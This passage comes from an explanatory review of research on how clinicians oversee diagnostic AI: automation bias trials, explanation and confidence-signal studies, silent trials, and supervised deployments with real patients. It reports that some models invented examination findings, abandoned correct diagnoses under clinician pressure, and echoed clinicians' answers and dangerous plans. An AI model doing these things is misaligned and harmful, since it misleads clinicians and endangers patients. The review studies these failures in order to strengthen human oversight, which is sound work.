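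In interviews, seven of the overseers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because the same note had to serve the patient, other clinicians and the billing department.

### Whether physician review improved the drafts

Physician review did not make g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate overall and may have made them slightly worse. Raters scored each list of diagnoses before and after the physician's edits. The edits improved g-AMIE's list in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and left the rating unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in 20.

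The same overseers improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios when the draft came from a primary care physician, and in 10 when it came from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. This fits what we would expect of a safety net, since a better draft contains fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that overseers could change to wrong ones. Vedadi and colleagues point out that it could also be regression towards the mean. A draft that scores unusually high partly by luck will tend to score lower the second time, even if the edits made no real difference.

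Edits to the rest of the draft tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up advice better. The overseers consistently corrected invented details when they found them and added safety warnings like the one for Amy, but these changes may have counted for little on the rating scales. Even so, the raters thought the overseer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE's cases.

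The overseers couldn't ask the patient a question, order a test or call an ambulance from the cockpit. They also didn't know which clinic or hospital the patient was supposed to be attending, so they and the raters may have had different standards of care in mind. Nobody measured how well the overseers would have diagnosed these patients themselves, so it is unclear how much their review could have added.

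Physician review is still useful because it keeps a licensed physician responsible for the decision and can catch a dangerous omission. But the study does not support assuming that a physician's sign-off makes an AI's diagnosis more accurate.

### Clinicians new to the workflow

The comparison with clinicians is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions and to discuss it with the patient, but here they had to withhold it from the patient. They had no training in doing so, or in consulting by text. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done better because they had more experience and because nursing courses put more emphasis on the patient's own account.

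In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Google's own summary of the study, Stutz and Harris (2025) write that the workflow probably underestimates clinicians significantly, and they warn against concluding that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. The overseers had no special training, so practice might improve their edits.

### Text chat, actors and selected cases

Text chat may also have held the clinicians back. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, point out that physicians are more used to consulting by telephone or video. They tested a newer version of AMIE by video against 10 primary care physicians, using 100 scenarios and no overseer. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. AMIE's advantage therefore does not seem to depend on making doctors type, although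 the physicians had to keep their cameras off.

Another Google study had the opposite result. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared a system called AI co-clinician with three physicians on 20 scenarios that depended on sights and sounds. The physicians scored higher than the AI on checking for warning signs (87% vs. 67%) and on physical examination (73% vs. 51%). The difference between the two studies could come from the newer model, the choice of physicians or the choice of cases. In the Shah study, the actors also did the scoring, and they knew when they were talking to a physician.

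AI co-clinician scored closer to the physicians on general rating scales for diagnosis and treatment plans than on checklists written for each case. In a depression scenario, for example, it did not properly ask about self-harm. Many of g-AMIE's ratings came from general scales, which can miss such omissions, although the warning-sign checklist covers some of them.

Shah and colleagues report that real patients in a later AMIE study rated its empathy considerably lower than actors had. Patients may also be less forthcoming than actors. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than those who believed they were talking to a physician. The g-AMIE study could not detect this effect because its actors worked from scripts and did not know whether they were talking to an AI.

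The researchers also chose the 60 scenarios, aiming for cases harder than average so that oversight would matter. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently, and half involved conditions that it does not. The 82% accuracy on this mix does not predict accuracy in a clinic, where many complaints are minor and some never receive a clear diagnosis.

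A simulation also removes the consequences of a decision. The researchers asked the overseers to act as if they were responsible for the patient, but no patient could be hurt and no one could sue. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless, but an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it means extra paperwork and possible harm to the patient if the AI was right. Physicians in that position may defer to the AI more often than they would in a study.

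In the video studies, AI co-clinician also sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fitted its working diagnosis. In a pancreatitis case, it inferred a type of abdominal tenderness without checking for it. A physician would struggle to catch this error from the note alone, because the finding looks plausible, and would have to compare the note with a recording of the consultation. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that an AI label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred.

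## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

In everyday practice, nobody may learn which AI errors a reviewing physician missed, so researchers plant errors in the AI's advice and measure how much worse clinicians do. These experiments test for automation bias and are the most direct way to learn about b in the earlier formula, the share of wrong advice that clinicians adopt.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

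Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 physicians in their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources.

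Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. According to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Physicians who received unchanged advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18.3 points lower with planted errors, also after adjustment.

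These averages understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases contained no planted error, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the physicians who read them, a 14-point average loss works out to about 40 points per faulty recommendation read.

An earlier experiment with mammograms found an even larger drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, rating 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was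 wrong.

Both groups in the Pakistani trial had the same training, cases and tools, so the comparison isolates the effect of replacing correct advice with wrong advice. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate errors that the wrong advice caused from errors that physicians would have made on their own and that correct advice might have prevented.

The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. Half the recommendations in one group were faulty, so a hospital can't use the 14-point drop in accuracy to predict its own. Clinicians might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare and they have stopped looking for them.

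### Too much trust and too little

Wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Clinicians can also trust an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet using it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight, which Rajpurkar called automation neglect.

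A warning that only makes clinicians more sceptical may therefore have little net benefit, because they would also reject more correct advice. A useful remedy has to help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation might do this by letting the clinician check the AI's reasoning. Jabbour and co-authors tested the idea before language models were common in medicine. They showed nine cases to 572 clinicians in 13 US states, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI advice made the clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the harm.

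Language models can produce written explanations, which may be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short history and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

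The last two columns of the table show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. One covers cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both correct, and the other covers cases where both were wrong. For the list, these columns and the AI's accuracy refer to the first diagnosis listed.

| AI output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong |
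|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. The comparison with the list is consistent with this conclusion, but the radiologists agreed with wrong advice just as often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a single diagnosis.

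Part of the advantage over the single diagnosis may come from the AI being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, although this restriction also removed cases where the AI's help mattered more.

The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain. The step-by-step version was 80% accurate, so it was wrong on only four of the 20 cases. Radiologists who agreed with a wrong diagnosis weren't necessarily misled by the AI, since some would have made the same mistake alone.

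Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians may see the list of five diagnoses as complete and stop thinking of others. This could happen even though the list looks like a safer format, since it shows alternatives and doctors often reason this way themselves.

Physicians may also be more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer when a source it cites supports that answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without AI on 736 case-responses. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if at least one cited source supported it, and 34% of the time if none did. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if at least one cited source supported the AI's answer,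 and 92% of the time if none did.

In the earlier example, a clinician misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients. The AI flags 60 of those errors and gives wrong advice on 45 patients whom the clinician had diagnosed correctly. Given these numbers, the clinician would fix about 20 errors and add 4 without supporting sources, compared with fixing about 46 and adding 29 with them. About 83 errors would remain either way.

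Citations can make clinicians far more likely to follow an AI without making them more accurate overall. The net effect on accuracy would be better if the AI gave wrong advice less often. Participants judged whether a source supported the answer, and sources were not randomly assigned, so the supported answers may also have been more persuasive in other ways.

### A confidence signal from other models

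A warning, unlike an explanation, can come from models other than the one that made the mistake. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such warnings in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

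One group also saw a two-part signal. The first part reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic expectation. The second part showed an accuracy rating for each case, with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the 14-point loss in the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. The confidence interval also includes gains too small to matter much in practice.

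The physicians saw both parts together, so the trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed. It probably accounted for most of the effect, since a physician can't tell from a general accuracy figure which three of six recommendations are faulty.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers put them into ChatGPT's advice, so they were not necessarily mistakes that language models tend to make. If all the models make the same mistake on a hard case, the light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis. A hospital should therefore test such a signal on errors that the AI made by itself and record how often the light turns green for them.

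The signal could also do harm if a red light on a correct recommendation made physicians abandon it. Rajpurkar's team found that AI advice harmed radiologists' performance when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposes a form of decision referral in which clinicians see AI help only when they are unsure.

### Whether the clinician should answer first

Someone who has seen an answer may find it hard to think of another, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Partly for this reason, Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, in routine use as well as in the audit.

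Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. After reading its response, they had to revise or confirm their answers. The system could show where the physician and the AI agreed or disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

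The group that saw the AI first scored 3.0 percentage points higher overall, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). It scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions also helped more when they came before physicians had formed their own hypotheses.

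These results are weaker evidence against the advice to judge first than they seem. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI scored higher on average than the unaided physicians, so being drawn towards its answers was usually an advantage. Judging first is meant to protect patients when the AI is wrong, and the trial did not test that.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does not guarantee that clinicians will catch its errors either. In the citation study, physicians first answered unaided, but they still gave up most of their correct answers when wrong AI advice came with a supporting source.

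More certainly, having clinicians answer first gives the hospital a record of what they thought before seeing the AI's response. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's response and fell in 12. Nobody could have counted those 12 declines if the clinicians had seen the AI's response first. Some of the 52 improvements may have come from taking a second look at the case, which might have helped even without AI.

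The order also affects the AI. The 58-case analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite comes from this trial. Everett and colleagues ran this analysis after the trial because the system's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just typed. When the AI answered second, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it answered first, the figure was 3%, based on comparing its diagnoses with those that physicians in the other group gave for the same case. For recommended next steps, complete overlap was 52% when the AI answered second and 24% when it answered first.

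The sample covered only two of the trial's six cases, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. The system had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers still influenced its analysis. A physician may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly copied the physician's answer.

The advice to judge first therefore needs a second condition, that the AI not see the clinician's answer until it has produced its own. Software could ensure this by saving the clinician's answer and sending the AI only the case. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement. In their trial, whichever went second could see the other's work.

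### How clinicians steer the model

In a follow-up, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the clinician's contribution is wrong. They tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed a case alone. The researchers then gave it the same case with either an expert's reasoning or misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, and told it to do its own analysis.

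After seeing the expert's reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained the answer. After seeing the misleading reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often. The effect ranged from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, one of the older models, to essentially no change for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

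The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, and physicians rated how dangerous each one was. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. An AI that repeats a clinician's dangerous plan is worse than no safety net, because it gives the clinician a second opinion in favour of the plan.

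Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. When a model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, the clinician argued for the right one. When it had chosen correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one:

| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
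| Qwen3 thinking model | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis when challenged, almost regardless of who was right, so its agreement carried little information. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis but also rejected most valid corrections. GPT-5 without extended reasoning was better at telling good arguments from bad ones but still abandoned nearly half its correct diagnoses.

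As a safety net, an AI that won't change its answer may be less of a problem than one that conforms to the clinician's view. The clinician makes the final decision and can overrule the AI, but can't benefit from an objection it has withdrawn. Lopez and colleagues suggest treating models that won't change their answers as a separate second opinion instead of a partner for discussion. With models that conform, they advise getting the AI's answer before entering any human reasoning.

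They also tested safeguards that need no retraining. When the prompt said that the clinician was not confident before presenting the misleading reasoning, three newer models regained the accuracy they had lost, and they still benefited from expert reasoning. Such prompts also made the models much less likely to repeat harmful steps consistently, but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from occasionally repeating the most dangerous ones. In practice, a clinician who is confidently wrong would not add the statement, so the software would have to add it every time.

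Another safeguard was to run each model 20 times and keep only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. On average across the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that got through from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful recommendations.

No physicians took part in these simulated conversations, and the researchers made the misleading reasoning wrong on purpose. The results show how much a bad suggestion can influence a model, but not how often clinicians make such suggestions.

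### Forced second looks

Cognitive forcing, an older idea that doesn't require AI, makes clinicians pause and deliberately consider alternatives. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The method tells people to think again but gives them no new information about where they went wrong.

Everett's trial also forced physicians to take a second look by requiring them to revise or confirm their answers, but here they had new material to consider. Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 never discussed a case with the AI beyond pasting in the required text, yet all 14 changed something in their answers. The requirement therefore made physicians reconsider. How well they reconsider depends on the advice they receive, and an AI that has copied their first answer gives them little reason to change it.

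### Whether a team beats its better member

Interest in these workflows grew after a disappointing early trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 physicians access to GPT-4 and compared them with 25 who used only conventional resources. Access made almost no difference, although GPT-4 did much better alone. Everett and colleagues later used the same six cases and scoring scheme with their customised system:

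| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median scores) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first (mean scores) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (mean scores) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

The customised system seems to have helped physicians use the AI's knowledge, since the AI's own score was no higher than in the earlier trial. But participants in the later trial also had more experience with AI, which may explain some of the improvement. Physicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in either trial.

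According to Amoei and colleagues, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians working with language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which looked beyond medicine, also notes a growing number of studies in which people working with AI failed to outperform the better of the two alone.

Whether this counts as failure depends on what the team of clinician and AI is compared with. Everett's system did well against unaided clinicians, which is the relevant comparison for a hospital that will not let an AI diagnose patients alone. Testing whether a clinician's review makes the AI more accurate requires comparing the team with the AI alone, and these trials give no evidence that review helps, at least for written cases that the model handles well.

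Results can be better when clinicians and AI systems diagnose cases independently. The earlier comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases also tested combined answers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because their different errors tended to cancel out. This supports collecting the two answers separately before comparing them, but it does not show that one physician looking at one AI answer would know whether to choose it over their own.

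### What written cases leave out

In a written case, someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and selected the findings worth mentioning. Everett and colleagues point out that this may favour language models, which learn from large amounts of similar text. A physician at the bedside might also notice something that contradicts the AI, such as how ill the patient looks, which a participant reading a summary cannot do.

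The time pressure of a clinic could also make automation bias worse. A session of about an hour can't detect deskilling, the gradual loss of skill that might follow if clinicians stop practising on their own.

Researchers have begun to make the tests more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (September 2026) studied AI suggestions that appeared while physicians were still talking to a simulated patient, and also reported a sign of overreliance.

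A trial with real patients was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA and checked whether physicians were copying its assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Wholesale copying therefore seems unlikely, but the same result could occur if physicians caught the chatbot's errors or if they paid little attention to it. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know which of its assessments were wrong and what the physicians did in those cases.

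## Early studies with real patients under added protection

Real patients give vague answers, forget which medicines they take and sometimes want to discuss something other than what they booked for. An AI's mistakes can also hurt them, so the first studies in clinics usually add a protection that ordinary care lacks, though each protection limits what the study can measure. Researchers can hide the AI's output from everyone treating the patient, have a physician watch the AI and stop it if necessary, or have a second clinician examine every patient afresh and decide the treatment.

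### How a silent trial works

Before a silent trial, researchers freeze the AI, including its thresholds, so that they can't adjust it to fit the results. They then connect it to the hospital's systems. Software has to identify eligible patients, fetch their scans or records, run the AI when a clinician would need an answer, and store that answer where clinicians can't see it. Clinicians treat the patients as usual. After a biopsy or later events settle the diagnosis, the researchers compare it with the AI's stored answer.

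Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that runs these steps for pathology slides and list failures that a replay of stored cases can miss. The mix of patients may have changed, or live data may arrive in a different form. The AI may also depend on a test result that is in old records but arrives too late to help a new patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also checking how often the AI receives data from kinds of patients it was not designed for. A long silent trial can also reveal gradual changes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results for 1,052 admissions over six months.

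### A kidney model that failed on live images

Some babies have a swollen kidney that recovers without treatment, while others need surgery because urine cannot drain. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe an AI they trained in Toronto to tell these groups apart from ultrasound images, which could spare some babies invasive tests. The AI did well on stored images held back from training. The researchers then ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, and it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not.

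The new patients were younger on average (35 weeks versus 61), and the obstruction was more often on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The main cause of the drop in performance was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and performance recovered when the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model.

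| Test of the image-only model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the format fix | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. The result after the format fix is weak evidence because the researchers found the fix by working on those same images. The second silent trial is a fairer test because it used 711 kidneys that were not used to find the fix. In that trial, the model correctly classified only about half of the unobstructed kidneys, so it would spare fewer babies further tests than expected from the results on stored images.

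Surgeons would probably have noticed an AI that flagged every baby, but they would have found it harder to spot a fault that affected only one brand of ultrasound machine. Kwong and colleagues checked for such differences in the second trial.

Hiding the output also protected the reference standard, which was whether the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, a false alarm might have led to an operation and then been counted as a correct prediction.

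### Estimating the effect of a planned safety net

A silent trial can also estimate how much work an AI would save. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, tested an AI called EAGLE, which examines slides of lung tumours for signs of a mutation in the EGFR gene. The mutation affects which drug a patient should receive first. Very low scores from EAGLE would count as negative and very high scores as positive, and only patients with scores in between would need the rapid laboratory test that every patient currently gets.

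The researchers set the thresholds on 374 earlier samples, then ran EAGLE silently on 197 new ones. Depending on the thresholds, 18% to 43% of patients would have avoided the rapid test. Between 96% and 97% of the negative results would have been correct, compared with 95% for the rapid test alone in earlier records. EAGLE returned results in a median of 44 minutes, while the rapid test took two days.

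These savings are hypothetical because nobody skipped a rapid test during the trial. Pathologists might order the test anyway. Doctors might also start a drug based on EAGLE's result, although the researchers say that full genetic sequencing must confirm the mutation first. The next step is to show clinicians the output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how the Montreal Heart Institute did this with an AI that estimates how well the heart pumps. The AI's output was hidden from clinicians at first, then appeared on their screens, and finally the AI went into monitored use.

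An AI tool can also run silently after launch to provide a comparison. At Penda's clinics, AI Consult ran invisibly for clinicians without access to it, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

Patients have to read the questions of an AI that interviews them, so it cannot go through a silent trial and needs a different protection.

### A physician watching every chat in Boston

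In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE ended the chat by telling patients which conditions they might have, as possibilities to discuss at the appointment, whereas g-AMIE leaves the diagnosis to a physician. Because patients saw the possible diagnoses immediately, a physician watched each chat live through a shared screen.

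Seven physicians took turns as supervisors. Their instructions were to stop the chat if they saw any of the following:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to end the session

After the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The patient then saw another clinician for the planned appointment. That clinician was meant to read the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had the chance.

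The supervisors did not stop any chats, but they stepped in with remarks three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, AMIE had described a past operation as if it were still to come, and the supervisor corrected the date. The first two remarks suggest that AMIE had left something out, so the supervisors were doing useful work.

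### What 100 chats without a stop can rule out

If a share p of all chats needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in a study of 100 would be (1 − p)^100. For a danger that arises in 1% of chats, that chance is 37%, so a study of this size would miss it more than a third of the time. The chance drops to 5% when p is about 3%, which is the conventional upper limit on the rate when a study sees no events. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit.

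The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If every patient had chatted with AMIE first, more than 40 chats would have needed stopping at a rate of 3%. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

The evidence for any one version of AMIE is even weaker, because the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats, as patients were waiting too long for replies. Having no stops in 50 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of nearly 6%.

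These limits apply only to patients like those in the study. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and the clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies. Participants needed a computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. None of them had to go to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needed to. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge or mislead AMIE.

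A stop also depends on the supervisor noticing the danger. The experiments with planted errors suggest that physicians would miss some dangers, so a study with no stops could still have included harmful advice.

The study had a single arm, meaning that every participant used AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in Google's summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that it therefore can't show how effective AMIE is compared with ordinary care. Live supervision is also practical for 100 patients, but in routine use the time physicians spent watching every chat would probably cancel out any time the AI saved.

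### AMIE's accuracy with real patients

Ninety-eight of the patients attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 90% of cases, with the match in the top three in 75% and in first place in 56%.

The reference standard was weak for many of these patients. In 52 of the 98, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, often because the illness was minor or went away. The clinician who made the original diagnosis may also have read AMIE's list first, so AMIE may have influenced some of the answers the researchers scored it against. Its accuracy tended to be higher in the 52 unconfirmed cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, though the difference could be due to chance.

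Physicians also rated the diagnoses and management plans of AMIE and the clinicians without knowing the source of each. They found no clear difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient and open the medical record.

### Two clinicians for every patient in Kano

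In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) let health workers in Kano, Nigeria, use an AI's advice freely but made sure that no treatment depended on it. They studied 660 visits to two private clinics between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma. In rural Nigeria, such a worker may be the only clinician available.

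The worker interviewed the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it without telling the patient anything about the diagnosis. A physician then examined the patient independently and decided on the treatment. Afterwards, research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them. Finally, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

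In the first few weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used ratings only from the 491 later visits, of which 450 had usable ratings. They kept all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on a physician's opinion.

The workers took the advice seriously. They changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw much less improvement:

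| Physician's assessment | Original plans | Change after AI advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| Short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 |

Only the changes for missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant. Tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. For treatment errors overall, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. A large benefit is therefore unlikely by the physicians' standard, even though most of the original plans had much that could be corrected.

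### Laboratory results

The tests provide a check that does not rely on anyone's opinion of a plan. The next table shows how many patients the worker planned to test before and after the AI's advice, and how many the physician planned to test. Patients without relevant symptoms counted as not having the condition unless a test showed otherwise.

| | Worker, before | Worker, after | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
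| Malaria present (15 patients) | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria absent (560) | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary infection present (15) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary infection absent (339) | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia present (49) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia absent (400) | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The AI's advice reduced needless malaria tests but increased needless tests for the other two conditions. Across all three, the workers would have tested 19 of the 79 cases before the advice and 20 after it. The extra tests may still be worthwhile, since a urine test cost only about 50 US cents. The advice did not significantly change how often patients would have received the right treatment for these conditions.

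One worker's original plan for a patient with malaria included a test and a malaria drug. The AI advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The revised plan was worse than the original, even though the advice was sound.

### Which advice the workers followed

The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each one would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

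Workers followed about a third of the suggestions overall. They adopted 37% of those that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away (calculated from the study's counts). These figures roughly correspond to a and b in the earlier formula, the shares of correct and wrong advice that a clinician adopts. The workers had been told in training that the AI could be wrong and that they should accept only advice they agreed with, yet they adopted unhelpful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones. They did better with prescriptions, adopting 52% of the helpful suggestions and 35% of the unhelpful ones. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%.

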